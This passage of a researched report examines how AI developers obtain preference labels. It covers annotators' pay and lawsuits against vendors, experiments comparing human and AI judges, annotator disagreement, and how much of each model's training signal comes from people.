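Other workers describe similar conditions. Vermes, in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, reports that a woman with a doctorate earned $55 an hour from Mercor until her contract ended after two weeks. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* quotes a communications expert who worked for an unnamed leading laboratory through another platform. The client sharply cut the time allowed per task, and she got no pay for tasks that ran over. If annotators lose pay for working carefully, their labels are probably worse, although nobody has published a measurement of this for a named developer.

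Surveys describe worse conditions. Vermes cites research by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, in which 22% of surveyed US workers who train AI systems said low pay had led to homelessness. In a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman, about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the past year. Both studies cover data workers in general, and a union is more likely to reach people with grievances, so the percentages may not hold for the annotators of any one assistant.

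### Lawsuits and complaints

Court cases have so far revealed more about the vendors than about the labels. Mercor disclosed a security breach in the spring of 2026, and within weeks it faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored its contractors' computers, shared the results with clients, and trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor called the claims speculative and strongly disputed them.

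Three earlier class actions challenged Mercor's use of independent contractors (Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*). A ruling might establish what the workers were owed but would not show how many comparisons they made.

After the breach, a Meta spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that Meta had paused its work with Mercor, which confirms that Meta had been a client. Reports also name OpenAI and Anthropic as clients.

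*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries in October 2026 about Outlier, Scale AI's platform for annotators. The complaints concern screen tracking and biometric identity checks. Scale rejected them, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, and regulators have not found any wrongdoing. A vendor that checks identities and tracks work on screen probably has records of who its annotators are and how long each task takes, and a developer could presumably ask for these figures and publish them.

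### Which blanks this evidence fills

A leaked document can show that an instruction existed on a certain date, but not whether annotators followed it or which model was trained on their labels. Annotators are reliable sources on their own pay and deadlines, but they usually can't identify the model. Katya's managers referred only to "the client", and the Bard raters didn't know which system had written the answers or where their ratings went. One rater saw an answer that began with a phrase associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google said that Bard wasn't trained on ChatGPT data, and the account doesn't explain how the phrase got there.

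Workers who speak to reporters may be unhappier than most, and anonymous accounts are hard to check. The Bard accounts deserve more weight than an account from one worker because six people gave them and the instructions confirmed part of what they said.

| Item | Google (Bard and Gemini) | Mercor's clients, including Meta | Surge AI's clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators | Perhaps 12,000 AI workers of all kinds | About 30,000 professionals a week by Mercor's count, not divided by client | Not known |
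| Pay and location | From $14 an hour in 2023; $18–32 for super raters later; some writers in Manila | From $45 in one advertisement and $55 in one worker's account; location not known | Not known |
| Instructions | Parts of the 2023 and 2024 guidelines | Not known | Safety rules of 2024, client unknown |
| Form of judgement | Comparison of two answers; ratings of helpfulness | Ideal answers with lists of criteria; ratings of conversations | Safe or unsafe, in the leaked rules |

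None of these sources gives any developer's number of comparisons, agreement rate, share of data discarded or share of labels that came from humans, and none reliably identifies the models that wrote the answers. For Google, they give annotators' hourly pay and some of the instructions' wording, both of which its Gemini and Gemma reports omit. For Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, they give little more than vendors' names.

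## Experiments that compare human and AI labels

Controlled experiments can show whether a model would have turned out differently if another model, rather than people, had supplied its preference labels. Annotators' accounts can explain how a label came about, but they can't show this. Few published experiments include people. Ai2's comparison for Tülu 3, for example, included only AI judges.

### Google's comparison of 2023

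In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared human and AI labels on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They had Google's PaLM 2 Large judge pairs of answers that people had already judged for OpenAI and Anthropic. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the same small assistant, PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

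The judge wrote out its reasons and then answered "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They asked twice, with the order of the summaries reversed, as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Nano, and averaged the results. If the judge gave a summary a probability of 0.8 when it came first and 0.6 when it came second, the label would be 0.7. The reward model learned to match that number, much as Apple's did with its soft labels.

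People then ranked the finished assistants' answers without knowing about these calculations. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first assistant won.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI labels against SFT only | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against SFT only | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

The differences between AI and human labels were not statistically significant. On harmless conversation, people rated 88% of the answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone.

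PaLM 2 Large had been trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning, so its judgements probably depended less on annotators' comparisons than those GPT-4o made for Tülu 3. That makes the result more impressive. But matching human labels is less of an achievement when the labels are poor. The conversations came from Anthropic's 2022 set, and in Nvidia's tests a reward model trained on that set was much weaker than one trained on HelpSteer2. The assistants were also small, and the tasks were simpler than much of what people now ask of chatbots.

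Lee and colleagues found that labels from a smaller judge, the same size as the assistant, still helped. The assistant trained on them beat the SFT version on 68% of summaries. Training on human and AI labels together did no better than training on human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining the two might.

### Human labels as a guide for AI judges

Skywork AI, a Chinese developer, found a combination that worked better, according to Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of them, models had written the prompts, the answers or both. The first stage of their procedure repeats four steps:

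1. Annotators label some pairs, which become the "gold" data. A model has already noted the type of task, how controversial the choice is and what a good answer needs, and the annotators check these notes. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a model run any code. They may consult chatbots, but the final judgement is theirs.
2. Skywork trains a reward model on labels made by AI judges and tests it on the gold data.
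3. For each gold pair, Skywork looks for similar pairs in the unlabelled pool. It takes eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong. Otherwise it takes 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the reward model gave to the correct choice. A p of 0.55 brings in four new pairs, and a p of 0.95 brings in one.
4. Several AI models judge the new pairs. Each one sees up to eight similar pairs with their human labels as examples and answers more than once, and Skywork combines the votes.

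The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, which used no people, Skywork trained a separate reward model on the gold data alone. It kept a pair only if the original label agreed with that model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage. This left 26 million pairs.

Liu and colleagues then tested which parts of the procedure affected the resulting reward model's average score on several benchmarks. In the first round, filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering with human labels raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points.

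They also compared the procedure over eight rounds with a version in which AI judges and a reward model did all the filtering. In some versions, they reversed the labels of pairs that the filter marked as the wrong way round and trained on those pairs too.

| Filtering | Start | After eight rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Models only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Models only, with reversed pairs | 70.5 | 74.5 |
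| Human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Human guidance, with reversed pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance therefore added about 5 points without the reversed pairs and 8.5 with them. The "models only" version appears to use the reward model from the main procedure, which had already been trained on human-guided labels. If so, the true effect of human guidance may be larger.

The human contribution is hard to isolate in these figures because the annotators had a lot of help. In another test, the same annotators worked in three ways. Their labels raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had the model's notes, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and chatbots. Each method used a different set of pairs, and the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the test began. So people alone did little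 better than AI judges alone, and the larger gains came from people and models working together.

Skywork needed fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, who were not paid for this work. The annotators made 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs, though elsewhere Liu and colleagues put the human share at a couple of percent, with an upper limit of 500,000 pairs. They estimate the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 a label. Even at $0.70, the total would be about $80,000, far less than the $500,000 contract Lambert calls small.

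These results may not apply to current models, for two reasons. First, Skywork couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models on millions of pairs, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether those models could do the job without people. When all the judges used in the project voted together, including later ones that could search the web, they scored 86.0 on seven benchmarks, level with Skywork's main 8-billion-parameter reward model at 85.7, which hints that the strongest models might. Second, these ablations measured reward models, and Nvidia found with its multilingual labels that a better reward model doesn't always produce a better assistant.

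### The test can favour one kind of label

Liu and colleagues also trained the same kind of reward model on each of the popular public datasets. The table shows five of their results, with each model's score on a test made of Chatbot Arena votes in the last column.

| Dataset | Judge | Average of seven benchmarks | Arena votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| Tülu 3, 8B mixture | GPT-4o | 68.7 | 63.9 |
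| HelpSteer3 | Paid annotators | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | Paid annotators | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Arena votes, 100,000 | Website visitors | 61.7 | 69.4 |

The Arena votes gave the worst average of the five but the best prediction of other Arena votes. Liu and colleagues say that most preference benchmarks use synthetic or automatically generated labels, so a high average may partly reflect agreement with AI judges. The datasets also differ in size, prompts and answers, so we can't tell from the table which kind of judge is better.

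### How often people agree with each other and with models

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement between human and AI labels on 300 pairs from its Chinese preference dataset, which was built with AI judges. Three doctoral students, all native speakers, chose the better answer in each pair or called a tie. The paper compares their choices with those of six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B.

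| Pair of judges | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Two people | 77–80% |
| A person and a model | 74–90% |
| Two models | 90–96% |

Models often agreed with a student at a higher rate than the other students did. This can happen when a model gives the usual verdict more consistently than people do. Suppose each person independently gives the usual verdict on a pair 88% of the time. Two people will then agree when both give it or neither does, which is 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79% of the time. A model that always gave the usual verdict would agree with each person 88% of the time. High agreement with people therefore means that a judge is close to the common view, but Jin and colleagues' comparison doesn't test whether that view is correct.

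*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for deciding when a model may replace human annotators. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person is closer to the others, then repeats this for each person. The model gets some credit for being cheaper. For example, if the model does at least as well as the missing annotator on 82% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 85%, a credit of 15 points means the model only has to beat 70%. The model passes if it beats this lowered threshold by a statistically significant margin for at least half of the annotators.

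Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. This standard is generous because a researcher who chose one model in advance might have picked a combination that failed. The datasets covered general labelling tasks, and the results don't show what happens when a developer trains on the labels.

Liu and colleagues had people and models relabel the gold data and counted how often the new labels matched the originals. Their figures suggest that the match rate depends on the kind of question.

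| Who relabelled | Pairs with an objective answer | Subjective pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without chatbots | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People outscored AI judges by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. Both were scored against labels that people had made, often with a chatbot's help, so the standard favours people over models working alone, and favours people working with models most.

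### Why annotators diverge

Ai2's MultiPref dataset is useful for studying disagreement because four people judged each of its 10,000 pairs, and the pairs they disagreed about were kept. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed it alongside Nvidia's unfiltered HelpSteer2 annotations. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, leaving out cases where everyone had called a tie or had only a slight preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Nvidia's published figure of 0.791 for HelpSteer2 measures agreement on helpfulness ratings after heavy filtering, so it isn't comparable.

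Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause, and a pair could have several causes. The most common ones were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
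| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long, neither of which is a mistake. The researchers classified the disagreements themselves and agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6), so the exact percentages are rough.

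Reward models' predictions mostly don't reflect disagreement among annotators. Ideally, a model would give each answer a probability near 0.5 when people are split or indifferent. A Skywork reward model from 2024 gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.84 when annotators agreed and 0.76 when most of them called a tie. Another model, trained to predict HelpSteer2 ratings, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they diverged. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label made the models less confident in general but no better at identifying disagreement.

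Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. It was better than a standard model at distinguishing pairs of answers that people disagreed about from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also found that AI judges consistently pick a winner where people disagree, which unfairly penalises models for refusing unsafe requests or asking users to clarify unclear ones. They studied judges that score finished models, but using such a judge to label training data would presumably teach the same bias.

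### Which writing habits the labels reward

Recent chatbots often explain what something is by saying what it isn't, with phrases such as "rather than". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether preference data encourage this habit. It estimates how much each phrase changed an answer's odds of being chosen, allowing for length, in two datasets with AI labels (UltraFeedback and Tülu 3) and two with human labels (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3).

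| Phrase | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "rather than" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| "not only X but Y" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| "X, not Y" | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| "not X but Y" | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| "instead of" | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

A ratio of 1 means no effect. If two answers are otherwise equally likely to win, a ratio of 1.37 gives the one containing the phrase a 58% chance of winning. People rewarded "rather than" more than the AI judges did, and the AI judges marked down two of the other phrases. So replacing AI labels with human ones wouldn't necessarily stop a model from overusing these phrases, and might make it use them more.

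Zamaraeva and colleagues acknowledge a clear weakness in the comparison, which is that answers with these phrases may differ in other ways that judges like, such as being more careful. They tried to isolate the phrase's effect by giving four of Skywork's reward models the same sentence with and without its "rather than" clause. All four scored the version with the clause higher. Much of the gain came from the extra words, but the clause still scored higher than a neutral one of the same length.

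A preference in the training data doesn't always show up in the model's writing. Zamaraeva and colleagues had Tülu 3 8B write research papers from titles and abstracts at three points: after SFT, after DPO and after training with verifiable rewards. The final model used "rather than" no more often than the SFT model did. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic used the phrase in nearly every paper, but outsiders can't check what those companies' preference data rewarded. Zamaraeva and colleagues didn't train a model on the human-labelled sets, so their evidence about those sets covers only what annotators liked.

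### The arguments for people and for AI judges

The evidence for using human labels is strongest on questions of taste. AI judges working alone fell furthest behind on Skywork's subjective pairs, and only people can say whether they enjoyed a poem. But annotators disagree about length and format, and a developer who keeps only the majority's choice loses the other preferences. Developers also don't always want the answers that annotators prefer, such as the long ones favored in Nvidia's English labels.

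A more speculative argument for human labels is that an AI judge that learned mostly from English text may well miss what is polite or offensive in other cultures. None of these experiments tests this properly. The Chinese pairs in Jin and colleagues' study came from prompts based on university subjects, where local custom presumably matters little. Hiring people only helps if they come from the culture in question, and 57% of the annotators for HelpSteer3's general part were from the United States.

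A third argument is that a judge can share errors with the model it judges, which is also a risk in DeepSeek-V4's design. Adding more judges may not help when models agree with each other over 90% of the time. Skywork's result is consistent with this, since a vote among several models barely improved the data until people supplied examples. People make mistakes too, and may know less than a model about code or mathematics. Annotators who check answers with a chatbot can repeat its errors. For questions with a checkable answer, a program is a better judge than a person or a model.

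Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human labels. Skywork's budgeting example assumes $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples and $0.01 for a pair filtered automatically. At those prices, $50,000 buys 100,000 human labels or a million guided AI labels. Cheaper labels only save money if they improve the model, though. Liu and colleagues gained almost nothing by adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to their starting data, but about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for their model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which was nearly nine times larger.

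AI judges are also more consistent with one another than human annotators are, and they don't make mistakes from fatigue. Consistent labels make a reward model easier to train, but they can still be biased, for example if a judge always prefers the longer answer. Disagreement among people can also be useful because it shows developers which prompts require a decision about whose preference to follow. Labels from a single AI judge would not identify those prompts.

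## How much of the training signal is human

Skywork's annotators supplied under half a percent of the labels in its final dataset, yet human guidance added at least 5 points to its reward model's score. A percentage of human labels therefore means little without the total behind it, and a developer could use at least four totals:

- labels collected, meaning every preference judgement the developer gathered from people or models
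- pairs trained on, after the developer has discarded some labels and added synthetic pairs
- reward judgements made during training, meaning every score that a person, model or program gives to a new answer
- prompts or training steps, of which some use a signal that goes back to human preferences and others don't

### Twenty steps of Nemotron 3 Nano

The human share for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano varies widely depending on which of these totals is used. The labels for its judge come from two sets of human judgements, HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena, and a synthetic safety set. Most of the labels collected are human, unless the safety set was larger than the other two together. The human share of the pairs used in training is probably lower, because Nvidia used only part of the Arena votes.

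Humans made none of the reward judgements in Nano's RLHF. At each step, Nano wrote 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, and a judge model made 16 comparisons per prompt, or 2,048 in total. By the twentieth step, the judge had made 40,960 comparisons, more than the 40,476 human-labelled comparisons in HelpSteer3.

Counting the human data more generously only delays the point at which the judge's comparisons outnumber it. Each HelpSteer3 label combines at least three people's judgements. Counting these separately gives about 121,000, which the judge passes at step 60. Adding all 140,000 votes in the Arena set to HelpSteer3's 40,476 comparisons moves that point to step 89. Nvidia's description of the RLHF stage doesn't include the number of steps. If the stage ran for 100 steps, HelpSteer3 would make up about 16% of all comparisons by people and the judge, and if it ran for 1,000, 2%.

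Older models have a similarly low share to Nano's. A reward model also scored InstructGPT's answers in 2022, and the share of reward judgements made by people is close to zero for any model trained this way. It is more useful to ask where the judge's preferences came from.

It can be hard to tell how much of the training signal is human, even for an open developer. Nano's judge started as an Alibaba model that already had preferences. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger model, whose judge Nvidia built from Ultra itself after SFT. Ultra's SFT data included chat answers by GLM-5, a Chinese model, and an earlier Nvidia judge had picked the best of several answers to each prompt. The new judge therefore started with some of the earlier judge's preferences before it was trained on any labels.

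### The shares developers have given

Few developers state what share of their training signal is human, and those that do measure it against different totals. The figures for Phi-4 and Tülu 3, and the lower figure for Skywork, are calculated from published counts.

| Model | Share | Of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGLM (2024) | All human | 221,866 comparisons for the reward model |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | Over 98% model-generated | SFT and preference data together |
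| Tülu 3 (2024) | No human labels | 354,192 preference pairs |
| Phi-4 (2024) | At most about 4% human | 1.09 million preference pairs |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | Under 0.5% human by count, a couple of percent by its developers' estimate | 26 million preference pairs |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | "Minimal" human annotation | Not specified |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | 33% of examples and 2% of text from the helpfulness specialist | Data used to combine three specialists |
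| Nemotron 3.5 Super (2026) | 20%, then 30%, sent to a teacher trained mainly by RLHF | Prompts in the stage that combined its teachers |

ChatGLM and Nemotron-4 look like opposites in the table because their shares use different totals. People supplied all the ratings behind Nemotron-4's reward model, so its share would also be 100% human if it were calculated the same way as ChatGLM's. The last two rows show how much of a late training stage drew on a model that had learned partly from human preferences, not how many labels came from people.

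SFT data is separate from preference data, because a person who writes an example answer isn't comparing two answers. Meta gives an unusually precise breakdown of Llama 3's multilingual SFT data: 2.4% human annotations, 44.2% data from other language-processing tasks, 18.8% answers chosen by rejection sampling and 34.6% translated reasoning problems. Multilingual data made up about 3% of SFT examples, so these human annotations were roughly 0.07% of the total. The 2.4% figure would be very misleading as the human share of Llama 3's training signal, because the model's preference data came from annotators.

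The exact counts in the table come from 2024 or from a stand-alone reward model, which is consistent with Lambert's remark that the balance of human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, apart from giving preferences, people now mainly contribute data by writing prompts and difficult tasks. The four totals exclude this work, so a developer could spend more on human data while the human share of its labels fell.

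### Preferences that arrive through a teacher

A training method that spread in 2026 makes the human share of the training signal harder to define. Xiaomi calls it multi-teacher on-policy distillation in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The developer first trains several specialist models, called teachers, for areas such as mathematics, coding and safety. A general model then answers prompts in every area and learns from that area's teacher.

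*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) credits Xiaomi with introducing the method and notes that DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra extended it to more than ten teachers. The method addresses a common problem in reinforcement learning, where improving one skill can damage another. Nvidia adds that when a single run covers many areas, each gets only a few examples per batch.

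The teacher doesn't choose between answers. For each token the student writes, the training system looks up the probability the teacher would have given it and computes

$$A = \log\frac{P_T}{P_S}$$

where $P_T$ is the teacher's probability and $P_S$ the student's. Training makes the token more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a user asks who won Euro 2024, and the student opens with "Great question". The student gave "Great" a probability of 0.30, while the chat teacher gives it 0.06, so $A$ is −1.61 and that opening becomes less likely. In another attempt the student starts with "Spain", which it gave a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives 0.80, so $A$ is +0.69 and that opening becomes more likely. If the chat teacher learned from annotators to answer directly, the student picks up their preference without a new comparison or a score from a reward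 model.

Developers vary the calculation. By default, Xiaomi adds a second term to $A$, based on a reward for the whole answer. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. This should give a more faithful signal than comparing them only for the token the student wrote.

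Human preferences probably influence Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly through the chat teacher. Nvidia trained that teacher in several rounds of RLHF, testing it on internal chat benchmarks after each round and collecting data to fix its weaknesses. The judge can also follow written principles, so Nvidia could change what the judge rewarded between rounds without retraining it on new labels. Nvidia also used some RLHF to keep a second teacher, for instruction following and factual accuracy, helpful in its answers. Nvidia then ran the distillation twice. Some teachers for the second run started from the first run's student, so a teacher for another subject could already have absorbed preferences from the chat teacher.

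Reward judgements are almost impossible to count in a stage like this. Nvidia used 1,024 prompts per batch, with one answer to each. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the teachers would produce about a million token-level signals per step, none of them a judgement that one answer is better than another.

MiMo-V2-Flash may not have been trained on human preference labels, even indirectly. Xiaomi's account of post-training doesn't mention them. It describes an AI judge that scored helpfulness and safety against detailed rubrics and reference answers, though people may have written the rubrics. The few human annotations used for DeepSeek-V4 would have influenced the final model through its specialist models.

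Nvidia gives the clearest figures for how much of the student's training goes to each teacher. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher" for Super, trained primarily by RLHF with some newly collected preference data. The student learned in two stages:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training steps | 30 | 40 |
| Prompts per step | 512 | 1,024 |
| Share sent to the alignment teacher | 20% | 30% |
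| Prompts sent to the alignment teacher | 3,072 | 12,288 |

That comes to 15,360 of 56,320 prompts, or about 27%. This is the best available figure for the share of prompts, but the human share of the signal could be lower or higher. It could be lower because the alignment teacher also learned to admit ignorance and to reason briefly, and because its judge, itself a model, scored its answers against a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4. It could be higher because the student had already been through a stage that combined RLHF with verifiable rewards.

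A teacher's share of the prompts is also a poor measure of how much the student learns from it. Nvidia raised the alignment teacher's share in stage 2 partly because chat quality had improved more slowly than coding and reasoning. Ultra closed only 17% of the gap to its teacher on one test of hard academic questions, but overtook its teacher on a test of computer-terminal tasks. Nvidia's table of these results doesn't include an Arena-style chat test, so the share of the chat teacher's preferences that Ultra learned is unknown.

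Not every lab uses this method. Lambert and Timbers point out that Microsoft AI combined the specialists behind MAI-Thinking-1 by SFT on the specialists' answers. The two also found no mention of the method for Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model. Human preferences would still reach MAI-Thinking-1 partly through its helpfulness specialist.

### Signals and disclosure by developer

The table runs from developers whose preference labels came mainly from people to those that relied on models and programs. Meta's newer models, OpenAI and Anthropic come last because their mix of human and automated sources is unclear.

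| Developer and models | Signals used | What it discloses about people's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu AI, ChatGLM | Human comparisons | Number of comparisons and the main criteria |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Human comparisons, used for a reward model and DPO | Rating scale and mix of subjects, but no total |
| Apple | Graded human comparisons; automatic checks | Rating scale and rate of disagreement, but no total |
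| Amazon, Nova | Human preference data, used through a reward model, DPO and PPO | That people supplied the data, but no total |
| Baichuan, ByteDance and China Telecom | Human rankings or ratings | How annotators judged answers |
| Google, Gemini and Gemma | Human preference data; automatic checks; model-based rewards | That human preferences were in use, but no total |
| Nvidia, Nemotron | Judges trained on human labels and synthetic safety pairs; automatic checks; teachers | HelpSteer data and instructions, but no total for the newest preference data |
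| Shanghai AI Laboratory, InternLM2 | Reward model trained on up to 2.4 million pairs | Total number of pairs, but not the human share |
| Alibaba, Qwen | Reward models trained partly or wholly on human labels; automatic checks | That people took part, but not how many labels they made |
| Microsoft AI, MAI-Thinking-1 | Reward model trained on human ratings; AI judges; automatic checks | How the three signals combine, but not the human share |
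| DeepSeek, V4 | Automatic checks; the model's own grading against rubrics; teachers | "Minimal" human annotation, with no number |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | Automatic checks; GPT-4o's labels | Number of pairs of each kind, few of them human |
| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Flash | Automatic checks; an AI judge with rubrics; teachers | No mention of human preference labels |
| Ai2, Tülu 3 and OLMo | AI labels; pairs from a stronger and a weaker model; automatic checks | Public preference data with no human labels |
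| Meta, Llama 4 and Muse Spark | Reinforcement learning; light DPO for Llama 4 | Nothing on who compared answers |
| OpenAI | Several reward signals, including users' thumbs ratings in 2025 | That trainers and users supply data, but no total |
| Anthropic, Claude | Preferences selected by paid workers; a published constitution | That workers select preferences, but neither a total nor a human share |
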